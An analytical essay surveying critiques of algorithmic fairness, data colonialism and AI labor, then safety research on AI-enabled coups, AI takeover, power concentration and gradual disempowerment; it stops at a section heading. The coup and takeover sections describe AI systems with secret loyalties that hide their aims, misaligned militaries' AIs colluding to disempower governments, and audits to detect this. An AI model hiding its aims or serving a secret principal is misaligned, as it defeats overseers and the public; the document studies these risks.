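Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the field has been testing the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter for a book published in 2026, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. He argues that fairness, if it belongs to anything, belongs to the whole system, including the institution, its staff and the people it makes decisions about.

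The best evidence for this comes from studies of judges, whose responses to risk scores had effects that testing the scores alone could not have predicted. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because, as Narayanan recounts, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, release increased similarly for both groups. Albright (2023) found that recommendations to be lenient widened the Black-white gap in lenient bail decisions even among defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. In Virginia, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores but relied on them less over time.

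Narayanan also argues that focusing on equal treatment can distract from worse problems. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still debate whether a court should jail someone for crimes they might commit. Companies sell hiring software as having passed a bias audit, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview program gave the same recording a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Such programs could treat every group alike and still demean applicants, and employers mostly use them for low-paid jobs. In the Netherlands, a scandal over false accusations of benefit fraud brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan thinks the main failure there was that people had no chance to appeal.

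Narayanan's account also complicates the idea that someone sets the algorithm's goal. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators usually find out what they value by choosing between particular policies, and cannot rank their values in advance. Machine learning traditionally requires a goal at the start, so the choice may go to whoever is most persistent, or to engineers who pick whatever is easiest to model. Narayanan writes that algorithms for allocating donated organs have favored getting the most benefit from each organ over other moral considerations, apparently without much public debate. Implied welfare weights would show which patients gained from such a change, but they could make an engineer's shortcut look like a deliberate preference.

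### What courts and regulators can do with a metric

The practical defense of fairness metrics is that they give courts and regulators evidence they can act on. Discrimination in hiring and lending is already illegal, so a lawyer can bring a case by showing a disparity, but not by showing that a system shifts power. Narayanan concedes much of this. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several partial successes, including changes to how Facebook delivers advertisements and Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. British police also changed a risk tool over worries that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. But he thinks such cases are rare.

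Not all metrics take the employer's idea of merit for granted, either. In American law, a selection rate below 80% of another group's often counts as a sign of discrimination. The employer with late shifts hired 20% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of one third, so it fails this test badly despite perfect predictive parity. It can defend itself by showing a business necessity, which brings its own goals back in. But here a crude statistic still leads to the question that critical scholars want people to ask, because the employer now has to give reasons for the late shifts and someone else decides whether they are good enough.

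*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes a related point about COMPAS. Choosing what to predict and how to measure accuracy requires value judgments, but once someone has made them, whether the program predicts what the court wants to know is a factual question. For instance, if a court wants to know who will commit a crime but the program predicts who will be arrested, researchers can study the difference without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

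Researchers can also use fairness statistics to study people in power. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) measured racial disparities in the decisions of New York City's bail judges. Black and white defendants might differ in how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again, so simply comparing release rates could mislead. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate each group's average risk and adjust for it. About two thirds of the gap in release rates arose because judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants of similar risk.

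Narayanan's criticism is convincing against anyone who presents a passed audit as proof that a system is just. It has less force against using metrics as warning signs, as he and his co-authors recommended in their textbook. Kasy thinks bias is worth studying as one cause of unequal welfare, though he rejects it as the main standard of justice.

A more basic limitation is that the metrics can miss the shifts in power that the proposal attributes to AI. Suppose the welfare agency hands its fraud software to a vendor under a contract that prevents officials from changing the score at which payments stop. The same claimants would lose the same payments, so every fairness metric and implied welfare weight would stay the same despite the agency's loss of control.

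## The view that AI companies act like colonial empires

A vendor that controls a welfare agency's software gains power over that agency and its claimants. Some critics believe that the largest AI companies have similar power over whole populations, and that the closest precedent is a colonial empire. Their comparison is mainly about the data, labor, land and water that companies need to build an algorithm, and less about the decisions it makes.

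### How data colonialism works

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have developed the comparison furthest. In their theory of *data colonialism*, companies take records of people's lives much as European powers took land from the late 15th century onward. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) describes a process with roughly three steps.

First, companies arrange daily life so that it leaves records. Data is often compared to oil, which is in the ground before anyone drills for it, but a driver's trips become data only when she joins a ride-hailing platform that tracks them. Second, the company treats the records as free to take. Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares this with *terra nullius*, the doctrine that let colonizers claim inhabited land on the grounds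 that it belonged to nobody. Third, people come to depend on the company. Once most passengers book through the app, a driver who deletes it loses most of her income.

The third step matters most for power. A company with a record of her trips knows a lot about her, but it gains power-over when she cannot afford to leave, because she then has to accept whatever pay it offers. Couldry and Mejias think most people are in a similar position, so they expect individuals to change little by quitting a platform. They also doubt that European data protection law can solve the problem, since it relies on consent and companies can combine data from many sources to make decisions nobody agreed to.

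The theory covers employers, delivery firms and data brokers as well as social media, and it applies in rich countries as well as former colonies. Couldry and Mejias write that they use the word colonialism "not as a metaphor", because colonial plunder helped pay for industrial capitalism and they expect data to fuel capitalism's next stage. But unlike a farmer who loses a field, a photographer still has her pictures after a company copies them, though she loses control over their use and perhaps some income.

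### Which parts of the comparison are literal

Other writers put more weight on physical resources. Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, describes AI as a technology of extraction that takes minerals from the earth, labor from low-paid information workers and data from everyday actions. The journalist Karen Hao explicitly compares AI companies to empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). In an interview with The Intercept (2026), she listed four parallels. AI companies take resources that are not theirs, such as copyrighted work and personal photos. They underpay the people who prepare their data. They control knowledge by employing or funding most AI researchers. And they justify their expansion as a civilizing mission against an evil rival.

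Hao goes too far when she adds that companies censor any research with inconvenient results. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), for example, criticized the AI industry while two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, which Google owns. The paper distinguishes colonialism from *coloniality*, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

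Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, apply the same idea to the supply chain. They argue that AI companies reproduce a global division of labor created by colonial rule, with secure, well-paid jobs in Western technology hubs and insecure or dangerous ones elsewhere. Like Mohamed and colleagues, they see this as a historical continuation of colonialism. Hao calls empire a "metaphor" in a passage from her book, reproduced on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, but she told the Turkish news site Bianet that companies "literally grab a lot of land".

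| Part of the comparison | What companies literally do | Where it becomes an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Land, water, minerals | Occupy sites, draw water, buy metals that others mine | They normally buy or lease under the host country's laws |
| Labor | Pay people in poorer countries very little for work the models need | Data workers can legally quit, though some miners in the supply chain cannot |
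| Data | Copy texts, photos and records of behavior, often without asking | The people recorded keep their originals |
| Rule | Set terms that users and small states struggle to change | They do not govern territory or command armies |

### What data workers earn

The best-documented case of data work is in Nairobi, where the San Francisco company Sama employed people to label violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT. Muldoon and Wu, citing a 2023 investigation by the journalist Billy Perrigo, report that workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour for nine-hour shifts. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The texts described murder, torture and child sexual abuse, and workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

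According to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers took home about 11% of that amount. Sama had to cover taxes, managers and offices from the rest, and it says its pay was fair for the region.

More recent reports suggest that little has changed. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports pay of HK$12 (about US$1.50) an hour in Nairobi. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents a task. She would need to finish 6 to 29 tasks an hour to match the top Sama rate. Kenya has no law on data annotation work. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people could work a full month without being paid and have nobody to report it to.

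These figures come from one contractor and a few interviews, so they may not be typical. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* notes that there is little empirical data on what these workers earn. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores companies on working conditions, gave Sama no points in its first assessment. Sama later supplied more evidence, so the zero may partly reflect missing documents.

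The workers have little leverage. AI companies need a great deal of labeling, but they can get it from many people in many countries, so no single worker or government can easily hold out for better terms.

### A data center's demand for water

The most disputed figure in Hao's book concerns a data center that Google proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago, Chile. In 2019, nine years into a drought, local activists went through Google's 347-page filing and found the center could draw 169 liters of drinking water a second. The book originally said this was more than a thousand times what the residents used.

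Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C., noticed that this would leave each resident with about 0.2 liters a day, less than a person needs to drink. The error came from a government document that labeled cubic meters as liters. In her correction, Hao (2025) compares the center's possible use of 5.33 billion liters a year with the residents' 5.10 billion, which means the center could have used about 4.5% more water than the whole population.

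In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) objects that 169 liters a second is only the permitted maximum. A Google site in Oregon with the same limit used about 20% of it. From that rate, he estimates that the Chilean center would have added 3% to demand on a water system that serves about 650,000 people. His own inputs give closer to 2%, and use at the permitted maximum would add about 10%. Hao replies that there is no agreed way to estimate how far below its limit an unbuilt center's use would be, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more at three centers in Spain.

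Hao also corrected a global projection. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, but this is the amount that data centers and the power plants supplying them would withdraw. Most of that water would return to its source, and consumption would be about 9% of the total, according to the study she cites.

Even at a fifth of the maximum, the center would have used about as much water as 18,000 residents, a lot for one customer in a drought. But the amount of water does not show who had control. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly revoked the center's permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. The residents had less money and information than Google, but they could go to a court that Google had to obey.

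### Extinction as an argument for power

Hao's fourth parallel, the civilizing mission, leads to a criticism of AI safety. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. In 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, concentrates power. In their view, developers use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability for harm they are already doing.

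They criticize the argument that AI will soon be powerful enough to save humanity or destroy it, and that careful people should build it first because somebody will build it regardless. According to this argument, those people need money, land and energy, and governments should not slow them down. Hao told The Intercept that OpenAI first presented Google as the dangerous rival, and that Silicon Valley now presents China that way. She added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changes the meaning of AGI to suit his audience, describing it to consumers as a wonderful digital assistant and to Congress as a way to cure cancer.

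Many safety researchers answer that they want to restrain these companies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about extinction before OpenAI existed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* treats the heads of AI companies as possible coup leaders. Safety researchers also point out that a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Researchers can test what a system can do without agreeing on what to call it, so Altman's shifting definitions do not show that the danger is imaginary.

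The critics are right that the warnings have often failed to restrain anyone. No major lab paused after the 2023 letter, and Elon Musk, who signed it, started his own AI company that year. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who said they were worried about safety. But a risk of extinction gives careful people a reason to race to build the technology only if they also believe that nobody can stop it, which supporters of a pause reject. The criticism is therefore much stronger against developers who cite the danger as a reason to go faster than against researchers who want them to stop.

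### Objections to the comparison

The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object to calling platforms colonial because historical colonialism involved conquest, slavery and mass death. They prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller role today. They reply that colonial methods always varied, and that at its core colonialism was a few people claiming the world's resources and justifying the claim as universal reason. Muldoon and Wu's account of the supply chain is a more direct answer to the objection because it includes forced labor in mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

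Couldry and Mejias's reply makes the concept very broad. If colonialism needs neither conquest nor foreign rule, it is hard to say which large-scale appropriations of resources it excludes. Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* calls their idea of colonialism "essentialist" and criticises its treatment of China. The sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 against treating every unequal relationship between countries as colonial, partly because doing so presents former colonies as passive victims.

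Consent is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people choose to use these services and governments compete for the investment. Masley sees a data center as a simple trade in which a country provides some water and gets a taxable industry. Mohamed and colleagues concede that data work can bring economic development and flexible hours. Unlike colonies, states can also refuse. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign an international declaration on data flows that they thought ignored their interests.

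Kinyua answers that a government's consent is not the same as the consent of the country's workers. She told the AI Now Institute that Kenya's educated labor is its "cake", and she criticizes governments in poorer countries for giving it away without demanding protections. Colonial powers also ruled through local leaders who benefited from the arrangement. In Pettit's terms, the test is whether people could refuse or renegotiate without ruinous consequences. The residents of Cerrillos could, at least in part, but a data worker with no other job and no labor inspector to call probably could not.

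A third objection is that ordinary market power explains the same facts. Companies with few competitors pay less and send work to places with low wages and weak rules. This accounts for both Sama and Cambridge Analytica without reference to empire. Data workers in the United States also report low wages and unpaid training, according to Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many data workers live in former colonies, but so do most of the world's poor. To support Muldoon and Wu's account, a study would have to show that companies treat workers in former colonies worse than workers in other countries with similar wages and laws.

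American cases are consistent with Couldry and Mejias's theory, which *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) applies to the United States government. But a theory that applies everywhere cannot explain why the worst jobs are in particular places. It does make a different prediction about remedies. If the problem is market power, breaking up a dominant ride-hailing company should help its drivers, because rival platforms would have to offer them better terms. Couldry and Mejias think reforming particular companies is not enough, since the whole economy is coming to depend on collecting data. They would expect the new companies to track drivers just as closely and give them about as little say over how their records are used.

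## The safety view: a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that people in power will stop depending on everyone else, whereas Couldry and Mejias worry that people are coming to depend on a few companies. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a small group uses its control of advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely leaders of such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects, and that it could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare.

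### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs help, and the helpers can refuse. One of the report's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon wanted the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal fired. The attorney general and his deputy refused to fire the prosecutor and left office. A third official did so, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency the next year.

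Needing many helpers to seize power can protect a country even when each helper is unlikely to resist. Suppose a plot needs 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If copies of one AI model fill all 100 posts, they will probably all react to the same order in the same way, so if the model has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, there is about a 95% chance that the plot stays secret. Real officials watch one another and often stay silent together, so the actual difference would be smaller.

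Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. To estimate how many such systems a company could run, they divide its computing power by that of a human brain. By 2030 the largest company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second, and estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which gives between 1 million and 10 billion systems. The world has roughly 20 million full-time researchers, so the estimate ranges from a twentieth of that number to 500 times that number. The calculation assumes that AI will need no more computation than a brain does for the same work, which may be wrong.

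AI systems have since gained some of the relevant skills. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that AI systems now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to patch them fast enough.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that advanced AI could free a leader from needing other people. The most direct is *singular loyalty*, where the AI systems in an institution openly obey one person. For example, an army under pressure from a rival might rush to replace soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, some robots may carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if the head of state was not planning a coup when the army bought the robots. A good rule is also hard to write in advance, because the courts and the head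 of state may disagree about what is legal during a constitutional crisis.

An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but in 2025 the report described such deception as basic and easy to discover. The danger therefore depends on whether detection methods improve as quickly as AI systems do. To help a small group seize power, secret loyalties would also have to go undetected until governments and armies relied on the compromised systems.

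A group with *exclusive access* to the strongest AI could seize power even if no army used AI. The head of an AI company might keep the strongest system for a few executives, on security grounds, while employees and the public use weaker ones. Those executives would have better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone trying to stop them. Controlling a small part of the armed forces could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. An elected leader might not need force, because he could use the same advice to find weaknesses in the constitution and gradually undermine his opponents.

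These routes can reinforce one another. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the head of a national AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Those systems build others that are secretly loyal to him, which the army buys. By the time he uses the army's systems against the president, the researchers who might have warned anyone are gone. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but not how likely they are.

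### The parallel with AI takeover

Safety researchers had been studying a similar sequence of events, AI takeover, for years before the report appeared. The main difference is that in an AI takeover the superhuman AI is misaligned, whereas here it does what a small group wants.

| | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Whose aims the AI serves | A small group's | Its own, which nobody intended |
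| Where hidden aims come from | Someone puts them there on purpose | They emerge during training |
| How the AI gains influence | Companies, governments and armies adopt it | The same |
| Who is in control afterward | The group, if the AI keeps obeying | The AI systems |

Cotra describes a takeover in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned. Even if their goals differ, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. If both sets of systems were instead secretly loyal to one company's chief executive, events would unfold in almost the same way until the end.

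Tests that look for hidden aims help guard against both AI takeover and coups by people using AI, whether a person planted the aims or they arose by accident in training. But making AI reliably do what its operators want protects people only from AI takeover, and could even encourage a coup, because plotters could trust their systems. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned.

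The parallel is weaker at the start of the process. A head of state already lawfully commands an army, while an AI system would have to obtain that authority or get around it. A human plotter may also be easier to deter, because he can fear prison.

### What counts as extreme power concentration

A few people could also gain control without a coup. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, also wrote a broader introduction to AI-enabled power concentration for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems. Her post about it, *New 80k problem profile*, defines the term as AI letting a small group of people amass "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". Because the power is unchecked, this is close to Pettit's idea of domination, but on the scale of a whole society.

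80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* compares a world controlled by a few people with the present. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Today's concentration is therefore severe for many people but falls far short of a few people controlling everyone.

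Researchers disagree about what counts as extreme power concentration. According to Hadshar, some worry mainly about one person or a handful holding unchecked power, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands. Some have in mind a deliberate seizure, while others expect economic forces to empower a few people who never set out to rule. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes the case of a developer that sells its AI to everyone but captures almost all of the economic benefit. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* focuses instead on the result, a state that no longer answers to its citizens and is harder to remove than any before it.

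The choice of definition affects what gets measured. If a ruling committee of 200 people took permanent control of the world, most citizens would be no freer than under a committee of ten, but a definition with a low limit on numbers would exclude this case. The broadest definitions include too much. They come close to covering what *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes, a loss of human influence that requires no seizure of power.

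### The 2026 estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted on LessWrong under the username nonplus (2026) on November 26, 2026 and also published in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed recent estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

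Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two largest are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader total only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

These figures are one person's judgments, fed into a simple model. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Dividing the risk into routes adds no evidence for the estimates, but it makes the reasoning easier to dispute, since a reader who thinks governments are slow to notice a threat can raise the 8%.

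The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would get about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). They would still need to add any chance that a few people take control with AI that is only partly aligned.

The estimate seems to conflict with *AGI and World Government*, an earlier piece also from Forethought. That piece weakly favors having a government-led project, not a private one, build AGI first, because corporate governance was never meant to control political power and a chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it. The two views can both be right. A company leader may be less accountable than a president but also less likely to succeed in seizing power, because the president can stop him. If the government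 ran the project, it would no longer be an outside check on whoever led it.

### Safeguards and the companies' own rules

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each of the three dangers. To counter open loyalty to a leader, they want rules requiring AI systems to follow the law, barring government AI from serving a party's interests, and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. They recommend auditing models, training data and code to guard against secret loyalty. To counter exclusive access, they want developers to share information about what their systems can do and to give several independent groups access to those capabilities.

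They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers. If each of three companies equipped a third of an army, a secret loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the other two thirds. But a third of an army is much more than a few battalions, so this would help only if the rest of the army could respond in time. It would not help against a president whom all three companies had agreed to obey.

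Government use of AI is the hardest to supervise. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, contracts often forbid a company to keep any data about how a government uses the company's systems, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check. As AI replaces staff, nobody is left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. A welfare agency can lose the same safeguard when AI replaces a caseworker who might have delayed a benefit suspension that looked wrong.

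One way to restore that check is to have the AI itself refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people gaining power are using a fair process, remain accountable, and are acting openly. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, calls this approach to conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

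OpenAI relies less on the model's own judgment of what is good for society. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* begins with "red-line principles" based on human safety and human rights. These rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make its own products, such as ChatGPT, less objective. This is a limited safeguard against one form of secret influence.

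Both approaches have drawbacks. Suppose a president orders the army to enforce an emergency decree that one court has blocked and a higher court has not yet considered. If the army's AI refuses any order it judges illegitimate, the company that trained its judgment has influenced the outcome of a constitutional crisis. If the AI instead refuses only what a fixed list prohibits, the president may get his way because nobody foresaw the case.

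A company can also change its rules. A critique in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, objects that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, while Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the text hard to amend, since much of it will need correcting. That is reasonable for a new document, but it means the rule against helping Anthropic seize power depends partly on Anthropic choosing to keep it. Outside audits and laws would make the rule much more reliable.

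### Whether anyone could stop it

Governments have armies, courts and police, and they can seize the buildings and power lines that AI companies depend on. This is nonplus's main reason for putting the company routes at only 8%. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues instead that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, including the state. That would be true almost by definition if a system were that powerful, so the dispute is over whether the government would act before then. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders might be able to hide how capable their best systems are, so a government that waits for clear proof could act too late. Even if governments could reliably stop companies, the larger part of nonplus's estimate would remain, because it covers cases in which the head of government is one of the people seizing power.

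Competition between companies might also keep any of them from getting far enough ahead. In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress in the first four months as three years would at recent rates. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a much weaker model from three years earlier. By the same estimate, this probably won't happen, so competition may well remain a useful check on companies, though it is a weaker check on a head of state, who can buy from all of them.

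Political scientists might object that a coup needs more than force. Soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, and a new ruler has to persuade officials, workers and foreign governments to accept him. One reply is that a ruler needs acceptance mostly because people can withhold their work. Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes and civil disobedience could fail against a ruler with enough AI workers. But he would need robots to run farms, ports and power stations, as well as software to write orders. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but such robots would also have to become much more capable. Until then, the objection is a strong reason to doubt that an open military coup would succeed.

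It is weaker against a leader who keeps the appearance of legality. In a scenario that Hadshar discussed with 80,000 Hours, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the most material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes. Much of the public would see such a group as legitimate.

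The last objection, from people who worry more about AI takeover, is that an AI system that could seize a country for someone might keep it for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI took power, and nonplus sets the problem aside by assuming that alignment is solved. This risk gives anyone planning a coup a good reason not to attempt it, but it protects the public only if the plotters believe in it. A general who wrongly trusted his AI systems would still overthrow the elected government before he discovered that he was not in charge.

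## The safety view: people could lose control gradually or to AI systems

People could also lose control without a coup or an AI takeover. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of *gradual disempowerment*, in which AI replaces people's participation in the economy, the state and culture until they have little influence over any of them.

### Why institutions have served people

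Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing. This dependence gives people leverage even when they make no demands. Kulveit and colleagues think that it may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

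In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people buy coffee with their wages, and farms and cafés produce it because people can buy it. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose wages and therefore influence as customers. Strikes also stop working once an employer can replace the strikers with software. This can happen even if employers don't want it, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose its business to rivals whose AI decides faster. Employing a person also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI.

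Citizens would still vote, but their votes could have less influence on the government. A government funded by taxes from AI companies loses little by neglecting schools, and one with automated police has less to fear from protests. Politicians might still pass the laws but rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret them, until neither they nor the voters could understand what the state was doing.

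The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and recommend material to one another could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

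Using one institution to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay every adult $30,000 a year, so nobody goes hungry. The government no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, but they now depend on its payments, which it could threaten to withhold from critics. The AI companies also have the money to lobby for lower taxes and win over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. People who have lost economic influence then lose political influence, which makes it harder to regain the economic influence.

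In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. A state funded by oil gains little from productive citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies funded by AI to have an even stronger incentive to neglect people, because oil states still need them as officials and soldiers. They suggest judging how far the curse has advanced by how closely a government's revenue resembles Saudi Arabia's, with AI in place of oil. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia,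 while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022.

Oil states vary a lot in how well they look after their people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a person from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and each still had the autocrat who took power in the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that autocrats spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. They doubt that this threat would protect people from a ruler whose AI could detect a revolt early and suppress it with drones.

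Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy, but on balance the evidence suggests that it often does. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores moved in line with those of other producers. Fifteen years after it, their scores had risen by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the trend. Government revenue fell, while protests and electoral competition increased, as one would expect if governments had been using oil money to buy consent. The rise was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980, by which time most exporting governments had taken over the revenue from foreign companies. For earlier peaks, it was about 8 points and not statistically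 significant.

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared 12 oil countries with weighted combinations of similar countries. After oil discoveries peaked, which usually happens well before production peaks, democracy was on average 8% lower than in the comparison groups. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change.

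The skeptics think researchers have blamed oil for the effects of other causes. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed each country over time and found no link between resource dependence and a loss of democracy. Smith and Waldner (2021) trace the apparent worldwide effect to particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, studied Guyana, where oil more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. The governing party refused for five months to accept that it had lost the 2020 election. Swenson and Schmoll attribute the refusal to ethnic division and winner-take-all politics, both much older than the oil. But *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools earlier studies, finds a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide that varies by region and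 by the quality of institutions.

If AI revenue works like oil revenue, autocracies and weak democracies are most at risk, and established democracies have some protection, though it may not last. Norway built its democracy while it needed its citizens' work and taxes, and it still needed civil servants and soldiers after it found oil. No oil state has ever been able to do without all of these people. The research on oil is therefore fairly good evidence about what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, but not about what happens when it no longer needs their labor or obedience. Researchers also don't know how much governments' need for their citizens contributed to the rise of democracy. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialization gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage by gathering workers in cities and making states rely on mass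 taxation and mass armies, but it acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

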